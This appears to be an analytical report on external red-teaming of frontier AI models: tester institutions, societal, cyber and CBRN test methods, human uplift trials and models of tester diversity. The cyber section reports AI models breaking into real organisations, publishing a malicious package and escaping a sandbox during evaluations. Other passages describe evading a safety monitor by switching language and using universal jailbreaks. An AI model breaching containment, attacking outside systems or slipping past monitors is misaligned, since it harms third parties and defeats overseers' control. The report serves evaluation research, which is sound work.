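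Their weakness is that they cover a narrow range of subjects. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo had produced with developers because the reports dealt with matters such as biosecurity, which fell outside the study. The organisations that get early access therefore do almost entirely separate work from the researchers who study bias, privacy and working conditions.

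### Government institutes and classified knowledge

None of these organisations can run tests that require secret knowledge, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Testers may need a security clearance to tell whether a model's answer is correct, but that clearance may forbid them from explaining to the developer why the answer is dangerous.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It didn't disclose what the testers found.

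After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked them against the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

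In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These figures mean that almost three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Conversations about nuclear subjects of any kind are rare in real use, so the test had too few harmless examples to show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm there. It did raise some after deployment, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

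The NNSA's main contribution was to turn secret knowledge into a list that people without clearance could use. No university or contractor had the authority to do this alone.

Governments have other reasons for taking part. In May 2026 CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other parts of government can also take part. But one stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand international competition in AI. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, so its priorities could change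 with the next secretary.

The government may also be a customer. The NNSA work partly aimed to find ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic has since introduced Claude at the Lawrence Livermore national laboratory and says it hopes to expand its arrangements with the Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent department. A department that plans to use a model has good reason to look for dangerous leaks but much less reason to publicise them.

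Government testers are most likely to neglect harms that no security agency is responsible for, such as discrimination in hiring, but they can look beyond security. UK AISI has tested Google's models since November 2023, and under an agreement announced in December 2025, the two will also study economic effects and models that follow instructions correctly but harm the user's wellbeing. So far, Google has described this new work as joint research, not as a test that a model must pass before release.

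### Does the institution matter apart from the expertise?

Two equally good biologists, one at a contractor and one at a campaign group, might both find that a model will correct a mistake in a dangerous laboratory protocol. They would probably agree about the science, but the contractor's biologist might report a faulty safeguard for the client to fix, while the campaigner might want to ask publicly why the company plans to release the model at all.

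Singh and colleagues found that contracted red-teamers who also did public advocacy often decided not to discuss a safety problem with the company, because they feared their non-disclosure agreements would then prevent them from speaking or writing about it. These testers had enough expertise to find the problem, so recruiting more biologists wouldn't have helped the developer hear about it, though different contract terms might have.

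Developers' own reports offer some indirect evidence that incentives can change what an organisation reports even when its expertise stays much the same. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta gave detailed accounts of bias tests for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague ones for the most recent release they studied, though it presumably still knew how to test for bias. An interviewee from an unnamed for-profit developer said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Outside testers may not respond to incentives in the same way as developers.

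The effect should be larger for some harms than for others. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't leak private information, so testers from different institutions will tend to report leaks. People disagree much more about what is fair. A contractor may not see a demeaning portrayal of a group as a flaw, while an organisation that represents the group may put it at the top of its report.

Including people from different kinds of institutions adds something beyond a mix of expertise, but only if they can behave differently. If a civil society campaigner signs the same agreement as a contractor, answers the same questions and reports only to the developer, the two have in effect the same role. There is still little evidence on how much institutional differences matter. A proper test would give equally skilled people in different institutions the same model and compare their reports.

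### Who is left out

The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no universities, campaign groups or community groups among the outside testers for any of the eight developers. Individual academics may still have taken part, as Emma did, and Google's anonymous groups included civil society organisations. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The only government bodies in the comparison are American, British and Chinese. The Chinese one, an academy under the industry ministry, tested Z.ai's models for general safety problems.

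Research after release is also uneven. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties paid most attention to American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those models are the most popular. They acknowledge that their sample favoured well-known models, but think the pattern would remain without that bias. They also had trouble reaching developers outside Europe and North America for interviews. Every university on their author list is in North America, Europe or Israel.

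None of this shows where red-teamers live, and developers rarely say, even when, like OpenAI in 2023, they have recruited for geographic diversity.

People in poorer countries take part, often as low-paid crowdworkers. Singh and colleagues describe large differences in what companies pay for each task. One interviewee, Pravin, objected that instructions defining harm can erase the workers' own values. A developer could recruit testers in dozens of countries and still have them all judge harm by its own definition.

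## How societal, cyber and CBRN experts test a model

The definition of harm matters most where testers can't settle by experiment whether an answer is harmful. A cyber tester can run an attack on a practice network to see whether it works, and a chemist can compare a model's answer with the published literature. But someone testing for insults, stereotypes or manipulation mostly has to ask other people what they think of the answer, and they won't all agree.

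### Societal risks

Testers of societal harms ask whether a model treats some people worse than others, or helps users mislead, radicalise or hurt other people. They usually talk to the model and try to get it to break a written rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Raters then read the conversation and decide whether the model broke the rule.

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, warn that translating English prompts doesn't always work for testing a model in another language, because many harms take a culturally specific form. A translated list of American racial stereotypes contains nothing about caste, so a model could pass the test in Hindi and still insult a large part of its Indian audience.

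Some developers use a second, weaker model to monitor conversations. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an attacker might get past this monitor by writing in a language that the main model understands and the monitor doesn't. A security specialist who speaks only English is unlikely to find this weakness.

In *STAR*, Google researchers Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied how much a tester's background matters. In January 2024, they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations in English with a proprietary model. For each conversation, a program specified the rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. The tester picked the topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, the program also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

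Two other participants then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. Medical professionals rated conversations on medical subjects, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. If the tester had targeted a demographic group, members of that group normally did the rating. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating. 286 people rated or arbitrated. Most of them had also attacked the model, but nobody saw the same conversation twice.

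To test whether the matching made a difference, the researchers also gave some of the conversations to people outside the targeted group. Members of the group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, and chance could easily explain that gap. The researchers report the combined rate for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits the separate figures. The hate-speech result is safer to quote.

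People who targeted their own group succeeded about as often as people who targeted another group, with no significant difference between them. If that holds for other models, a developer that can't match both attackers and raters to the targeted group should focus on matching the raters.

Weidinger and colleagues also read a sample of the raters' explanations, and the two sets of raters seemed to notice different things. Members were more likely to object when the model alluded to their group without naming it, or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when a user made an offensive remark and the model didn't challenge it. They also seemed more willing to excuse a conversation because the model had refused at some point or added a disclaimer.

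A tester from another field could easily make the same mistake. Someone who normally attacks safeguards would probably count the disclaimer as a success for the developer, because the safeguard had some effect. A member of the group may reasonably answer that the output is still insulting, even with a warning attached.

Some of the disagreement was less informative. Some raters thought that a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, while others read the instructions differently. Some blamed the attacker for tricking the model. Overall, the raters scored about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Settling these disagreements by majority vote could discard the only informed opinion, for example when one rater in five belongs to the group under attack and sees an allusion that the other four miss. The arbitration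 step at least keeps that opinion on record, with the reasons for it.

Matching has its own limits. One member of a group can't speak for all of it, and the researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. They also limited the demographic targets to race and gender. Combining the two still revealed a difference that testing each separately would have missed. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced stereotypes, but it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men.

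Specific instructions also affect what testers look at. The researchers compared STAR's conversations with those from an earlier Anthropic exercise and the DEF CON event, which both gave testers more freedom. Anthropic's testers had focused on crime and other malicious requests, and the DEF CON participants on passwords and personal data. STAR's testers concentrated on racial and gender bias, as the researchers intended. The researchers acknowledge that specialists may find such instructions restrictive.

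None of the three exercises closely resembled the conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory, which were mostly about advice, code and refusals. This suggests that the testers were imagining users rather different from the model's actual ones. It doesn't prove that they missed serious harms, because people flag useless answers as well as harmful ones.

Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro worked on a much larger scale in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, they sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harms to democracy, with an emphasis on malicious users. They sorted the answers with an automatic classifier that subject experts had validated, and found a low rate of overtly harmful ones, though Google doesn't give the rate. A classifier can check far more answers than a panel of raters, but the reported result covers only overt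 harm, and such a test may miss an allusion that divides human raters.

Counting harmful answers also doesn't measure how they affect people. To study manipulation, Google ran its own experiment with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause.

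Gemini 3 Pro changed minds and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures. It also used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't significantly more effective. A tester who only counted the techniques would have concluded that the new model was more dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In a test of influence campaigns, a helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. An expert on propaganda could judge whether the messages looked professional, but not whether real people would have believed them.

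Mental health raises a similar difficulty, since a reply can be kind and accurate while months of such replies leave someone dependent on the model. The UK AI Security Institute says that over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and its methods include randomised trials of emotional dependence. Even a slightly longer conversation can change the results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. A tester who sends only one message per conversation, as is normal in large automated tests, will learn little about a harm that builds up slowly.

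### Cyber risks

Cyber testers want to know whether a model would make a damaging attack cheaper or faster, or let someone carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't. They usually give the model a target on a private network, some tools and a goal, which is often to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. If the model returns the flag, the attack worked.

An isolated challenge tests a single skill, such as exploiting a known software flaw. A simulated network, also called a cyber range, requires several skills in the right order. The model has to look around, break in, find out what else is connected and break in again.

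Google DeepMind worked with an outside company to develop both isolated challenges and simulations of a complete attack, then ran them itself on Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest isolated challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 new simulations.

Part of this gap arises because the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose an attack has seven stages and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole attack in 48% of attempts. At 50% per stage, it will complete fewer than 1%. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because a model can sometimes go back and try another route, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the next.

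The scoring rule also affects the results. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The 98% figure is relevant to attackers who can keep trying unnoticed, but if a failed attempt would expose them, their chance of success is much closer to 2%.

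The external evaluators of Gemini 3 Pro used scenarios closer to real operations. They found the model was faster than people at some tasks, including well-defined uses of tools and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It had more trouble with hard tasks. Google says its own cyber team found these results consistent with the internal ones, but gives no success rate for the external tests.

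The UK AI Security Institute gives success rates for its tests, which it sorts by how much experience a person would need. By October 2025, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks, suitable for someone with less than a year's experience, 50% of the time on average, up from below 9% in late 2023. During 2025, the institute also tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

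The models did worse on one of the institute's simulated networks, which contained nine flags. They got better at finding the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two. The institute reported these three separately, so even these figures don't measure a complete attack.

These results are about a year old. At the time, the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released. The 2025 tests are therefore a better guide to the method than to what current models can do.

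The tester's engineering also affects the score. The institute spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and access to tools, and raised the model's success rate by almost ten percentage points. Someone from another field who used a basic set-up could report that the model was weak when the set-up was largely responsible.

Interpreting a success takes expertise too. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the isolated challenges, 2 of them using shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's specialists read the records of those two attempts and counted both as solved, because they judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them the proper way. A tester with no cyber experience would probably have accepted the two correct flags without noticing the shortcuts, or noticed them and thrown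 out two valid results.

### When cyber tests reached real organisations

A practice network is harmless only as long as the model can't leave it. This is hard to ensure because realistic tests often give the model some contact with the outside world. In Google's cyber tests, for example, the model could run commands and search the web.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations that dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

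OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the disclosure, and OpenAI also described two cases in which models had overstepped its testing partners' boundaries. Escapes of this kind are therefore not limited to one company's models.

The following month, Anthropic said in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt presumably gave it time to check whether other test environments had similar faults. After finding one misconfigured network, a developer can't assume the others are sound, and each further run of a capable model risks another break-in.

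Anthropic changed its view of the models as well as the test environments. In its September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic considered the incident low in severity.

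Containing the model is now as much a part of an outside cyber group's job as writing good challenges. If a model will attack whatever it can reach, a developer can't safely lend it to a firm that can't contain it, even one with excellent hackers and very realistic targets. At a minimum, a firm needs to control every connection out of the test network, watch the model while it works and be able to stop it.

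Containment makes testing less realistic. A model that normally downloads tools and looks up documentation will score lower without an internet connection, so the developer may underestimate what it can do. The testing firm can copy the necessary websites and software into the closed network, but that costs money and someone has to predict what the model will need. Small groups will find this harder than established firms or government institutes will.

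### CBRN risks

CBRN testers estimate uplift, which is how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker. They can't test the whole task, even in simulation, because nobody will build a weapon to check whether the model's instructions work.

Google DeepMind tests models with scenarios that experts design. The experts specify the attacker and the attacker's resources, then divide the scenario into stages. For each stage, they have a short summary of what the attacker could learn from the internet alone. They then try to get better information from the model.

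The nuclear results for Gemini 3 Pro show why this web baseline matters. Google's red-teamers found that the answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that wasn't already on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiological risks, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information, and its answers lacked detail or got sequences of steps wrong. The red-teamers concluded that it offered minimal uplift in all four areas to attackers with low to medium resources.

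A tester from another field would probably misread these answers. A jailbreak specialist might treat any detailed reply as a serious finding. A chemist who doesn't know weapons could confirm that the chemistry was right without knowing which step attackers usually fail at. Someone who judged only accuracy would rank the nuclear answers the most dangerous.

Getting an answer out of a model and judging that answer are also separate jobs. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes in one system, using a publicly known weakness. In another system, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method of attack. The difference is a good measure of how much the safeguards had improved. But the institute points out that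 a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

Google's external evaluators saw some value for trained users in chemistry and biology, but little or even negative value for others. They attributed this to a lack of detail and novelty compared with open sources. A chemist can easily fill in a missing step, but a beginner may not know it is missing and could waste a week on the result, which may be why the value was sometimes negative.

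The external evaluators rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They also found its answers too incomplete and impractical to provide significant uplift. Google says this is consistent with its internal results, although its own red-teamers had described the uplift as minimal. The two ratings may be compatible, since a model could have some potential for misuse without adding much to what is already on the web. But Google doesn't explain where the evaluators drew the line between minimal and moderate, so it is hard to know how worrying the higher rating is.

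Anthropic's expert exercise on Claude Mythos Preview had similar results. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety results, more than a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4. They thought it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently provide new insights.

Anthropic could use the Mythos results when it assessed Claude Opus 4.7. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the company was comfortable with Mythos on biology, and Opus 4.7 was weaker. Opus 4.7 was relatively strong in chemistry, though this seems to have caused little alarm. Relying on results from an earlier, more capable model saves a lot of expert time, but each subject has to be compared separately, because a model can be weaker overall and still know more chemistry.

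By September 2026, Anthropic's conclusions had become more serious. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one, but says it is somewhat uncertain about this.

### Why expert judgement can't replace a trial

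A biologist can see that a model's answer is correct but can only guess whether a beginner could use it, because the biologist has spent years learning what the answer leaves out. To find out, researchers have to give the model to novices and compare them with novices who don't have it.

The cheapest version is a written exercise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The participants came from two contracting companies, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

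The UK AI Security Institute did a similar comparison for laboratory protocols. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who used only the internet. This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the other group did.

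In a later trial that *Section 2* summarises, virology protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. None of the protocols was complete. Mythos seems to have helped, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so averages like these may partly reflect who happened to take part.

A written protocol does not guarantee a working experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. It is the largest public trial of its kind and the best available evidence on how badly experts can misjudge a novice's progress.

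The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the models alongside the web and 76 to use the web alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

For eight weeks the participants worked on five tasks that together represent how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff taught them how to work safely but not how to do the tasks or use the equipment. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

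| Completed the central tasks | Web only | Web and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) implied that about 21 of the 77 participants with language models would succeed. Four of them succeeded, as did five of the 76 who used only the web.

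With so few successes in either group, the trial had little power to detect a difference, so it does not show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning the models could have cut participants' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The forecasters' predictions implied a ratio of 2.25, which falls within that range. They clearly overestimated how many people would succeed, but may not have been as wrong about how much the models would help.

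The other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of uncertainty included the possibility of no effect.

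The experts had also misjudged which tasks were difficult. The researchers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep everything sterile and recognise healthy cells by eye. But more than half of the web-only group managed it. The later work with DNA and viruses proved much harder than the experts had expected. If experts are wrong about where beginners get stuck, they will also be wrong about which of a model's answers would help beginners most.

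Some of the trouble came from how novices used the models. When participants had to choose DNA sequences and reagents, the models often gave them wrong ones. An expert would probably have spotted the mistake, asked again and given the model credit for the corrected answer, but many novices couldn't do this. Two in five never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

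Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, the novices who interacted most with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither result is strong evidence about whether using a model more helps people succeed, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder.

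The Panoplia Laboratories trial that Google considered for Gemini 3 Pro may be the same trial as Hong's. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund both, and participants in both used Gemini 2.5 models, but Hong and most of the other researchers belong to a different organisation, Active Site.

Laboratory trials have weaknesses that expert exercises don't. In this one, the participants were volunteers who didn't want to hurt anyone, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would need to obtain. The models also changed during the study, with GPT-5 released in August 2025. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026, so a weak effect in mid-2025 is no reason to dismiss Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5.1.

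A developer about to release a model can't wait eight weeks for the laboratory work and several more months for the analysis, so it will still need experts to judge the model. But it can use trials of older models to learn how far and in which direction those experts tend to be wrong.

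## Whether mixed groups find more harms

A chemist can judge answers about chemistry that a hacker would misread. But on a fixed budget, hiring the chemist means giving up another hacker, who might also have found something. Whether a mixed group finds more depends on how much its members' findings overlap and how badly each member does outside their own field. A simple probability model helps separate the two effects.

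### A model of coverage

Suppose that a tester of type k finds flaw j with probability p(k, j), and that n(k) testers of each type work independently. Each tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − p(k, j). The chance that the whole group misses it is the product of these terms, one for each tester:

P(group misses flaw j) = ∏ₖ (1 − p(k, j))ⁿ⁽ᵏ⁾

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that somebody finds the flaw. Adding those chances over all the flaws gives the number the group should expect to find.

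In an example with made-up numbers, an AI model has 30 flaws, ten each in societal, cyber and CBRN risks, and the developer can afford 12 testers. A specialist has a 0.3 chance of finding each flaw in their own area and a 0.02 chance of finding each flaw outside it.

Twelve specialists from one area will find almost all ten flaws there, because the chance that all twelve miss a given flaw is 0.7¹², or about 0.01. They will also find about four of the other 20, or 14 in total. If the developer hires four specialists from each area instead, the chance that the group misses a given flaw is 0.7⁴ × 0.98⁸, or about 0.20, so the mixed group should find about 24 of the 30.

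The mixed group has an advantage because each additional specialist in the same area finds fewer new flaws. The first four specialists in an area would find 7.6 of its ten flaws on their own, and eight more would add only 2.3.

Now suppose the developer hires 12 generalists, each with a 0.15 chance of finding any given flaw, whatever its area. Together they should find about 26 flaws, more than the mixed specialists, and they should still find more whenever that chance is above about 0.12. The comparison slightly favors the generalists, because at 0.15 each finds 4.5 flaws on average working alone, while a specialist finds only 3.4. But if each generalist also found 3.4, the 12 together would still find about 23, one fewer than the mixed specialists. Most of the benefit of a mixed group comes from having somebody look in every area, which generalists also do.

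The result is sensitive to how well specialists do outside their own area:

| Specialist's chance of finding a flaw in another area | Flaws found by 12 from one area | Flaws found by 4 from each area | Rate generalists need to match the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 14.2 | 23.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 19.1 | 25.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 0.17 |

Mixing the specialists more than doubles the number of flaws they find in the top row, but adds fewer than three in the bottom row. The case for hiring specialists in a field is therefore stronger when everyone else does poorly there.

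A generalist's chance of finding a harm probably varies a lot between fields. STAR's testers did about as well when they targeted other demographic groups as when they targeted their own, so a generalist's chance of provoking a stereotype is well above zero. But a generalist who gets a detailed answer about a nerve agent may not know whether the answer is dangerous. A developer might sensibly use generalists for much of the testing for societal harms and save its specialists for CBRN.

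Counting flaws equally also favours an even split. Suppose each CBRN flaw does ten times as much harm as a flaw elsewhere, so that a group that finds every flaw scores 120. An even split scores about 95, while 12 CBRN specialists score about 103. The best division is eight CBRN specialists and two from each of the other areas, which scores about 107. A developer that worries mainly about one kind of catastrophe can therefore justify choosing mostly specialists in that area, but should still include a few people from other fields.

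### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that testers work independently. In practice, people in the same field often learn the same methods, read the same papers and try the same things first. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes one reason for this overlap. In many search problems, the best individual strategies are similar, so a group of top performers tends to try similar approaches. A more varied group tries a wider range of approaches, and although many of them fail, its members are less likely to all get stuck at the same point.

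Suppose that all the specialists in each area trained the same way and therefore miss the same half of its flaws. Each specialist finds any given flaw in the other half with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.3, so each tester appears to do as well as before. But 12 specialists from one area find only five of its ten flaws, about as many as two fully independent specialists would find.

The mixed group's total also drops, from 24 to 17. Recruiting across fields does little about blind spots within a field, since a hacker is unlikely to notice what every chemist overlooks.

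A better remedy is to hire people from the same field who trained differently. If two of the four specialists in each area can see half the flaws and the other two can see the other half, the group finds 26 flaws. On paper, the specialists in these two groups have the same expertise and success rate.

A second evaluator in the same subject is more valuable than it looks. A second biosecurity group might mostly have repeated SecureBio's findings on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI couldn't have known that without hiring one.

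### Flaws that need two skills

Specialists can find some flaws only by working together. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous chemistry request in English but answers it in a mixture of English and Telugu. A chemist who speaks only English knows what to ask but can't write the prompt in that mixture or read the reply. A Telugu speaker with no chemistry can write fluent prompts but doesn't know what to ask or whether the answer is correct.

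In the formula, the chemist and the linguist each have a zero chance of finding the flaw, so every term in the product is 1. The group will miss it whether the developer hires one of each or a hundred. Separate specialist groups have this problem however good they are, because each reports only what it can recognise. To find the flaw, the developer has to add a new type of tester, such as a chemist fluent in Telugu, or have a chemist and a Telugu speaker work together.

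In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" in high-risk fields and recommends combining it with technical expertise, both when designing a test and when grading the answers. It advises developers to test combinations of language, cultural context and either fluency or expertise. Testing each language with a single fluent speaker would miss attackers who mix languages, dialects and technical jargon in one prompt.

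Machine translation would only partly help the English-speaking chemist. Translated prompts often sound unnatural and can drift in meaning, and they don't resemble the romanised spelling or mixed languages that an attacker might use to get past a filter. A translation service that nobody has vetted could also leak the prompts.

Finding some flaws may require knowledge of local rules as well as biology and the local language. The Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials. An answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could help an attacker there, because the attacker could buy the materials it mentions.

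The Forum acknowledges that people with expertise in both a risk area and a language are scarce, and three risk areas and ten languages already make 30 combinations. Export controls may also restrict who can see the technical material. The Forum therefore suggests testing the highest-priority languages fully and giving the others basic or minimal coverage. It wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because an attacker can choose a language that few people use.

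It is uncertain how common such flaws are. The Forum cites an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. This is good evidence that people with local knowledge can find local harms, but recognising most of those harms takes no technical training. The Forum says researchers still have more to learn about how cultural weaknesses affect a model when it comes to CBRN and cyber risks. The argument for pairing linguists with chemists is sound, but so far it is based mostly on reasoning from related subjects.

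### The theorem that diversity beats ability

People who argue for diverse groups often rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. (Lu Hong is not the Hong who led the laboratory trial of novices.) The theorem is about people who build on one another's work, which the coverage formula doesn't account for.

In the theorem, a group looks for the single best solution in a finite set. Each solver takes a solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. The solvers take turns, each starting from the best solution so far, and the group stops when none of them can improve it.

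*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing value. One solver can turn a into b and c into d, while another can only turn b into c. The first does better alone, but when it starts from a it gets stuck at b, as would ten copies of it. Together, the two solvers can go from a to b to c to d.

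The third solver adds nothing to the group, even though the second and third have the same average score when they work alone. The group benefits from a person who can take a step that no one else can. A developer can't identify that person from a list of individual scores or professions.

Lu Hong and Scott Page assume that every solver sometimes fails, that one solver is the best on average, and that at least one solver can improve any solution except the best. They conclude that a large enough group picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger random pool. Page summarised this as "diversity trumps ability" and said that employers shouldn't necessarily rank applicants by a crude ability score and hire the top ones.

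In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you roll the die 50 times, the resulting group almost certainly includes all six solvers, so it always finds the best solution. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best, you almost certainly get 50 copies of the same solver, who sometimes fails. The first, "diverse" group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one.

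The theorem doesn't show whether a developer with 12 places should choose the 12 best testers or 12 varied ones, because it relies on clones of one person, and no employer can hire clones. Two excellent chemists differ from each other and can divide the work between them, which the theorem's clones can't do.

Thompson also repeated a computer simulation that Lu Hong and Page had run alongside the theorem. It had 6,840 possible solvers, each searching 2,000 points with a different sequence of three step sizes. Like them, she found that ten random solvers beat the ten best. But when she chose ten solvers to be as different as possible, by Lu Hong and Page's measure, the group did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

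Other researchers have disputed this. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and argues that researchers need a clearer idea of what diversity is and how to measure it. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. These replies don't justify the advice to employers, because a theorem can be valid without applying to a group that has no clones.

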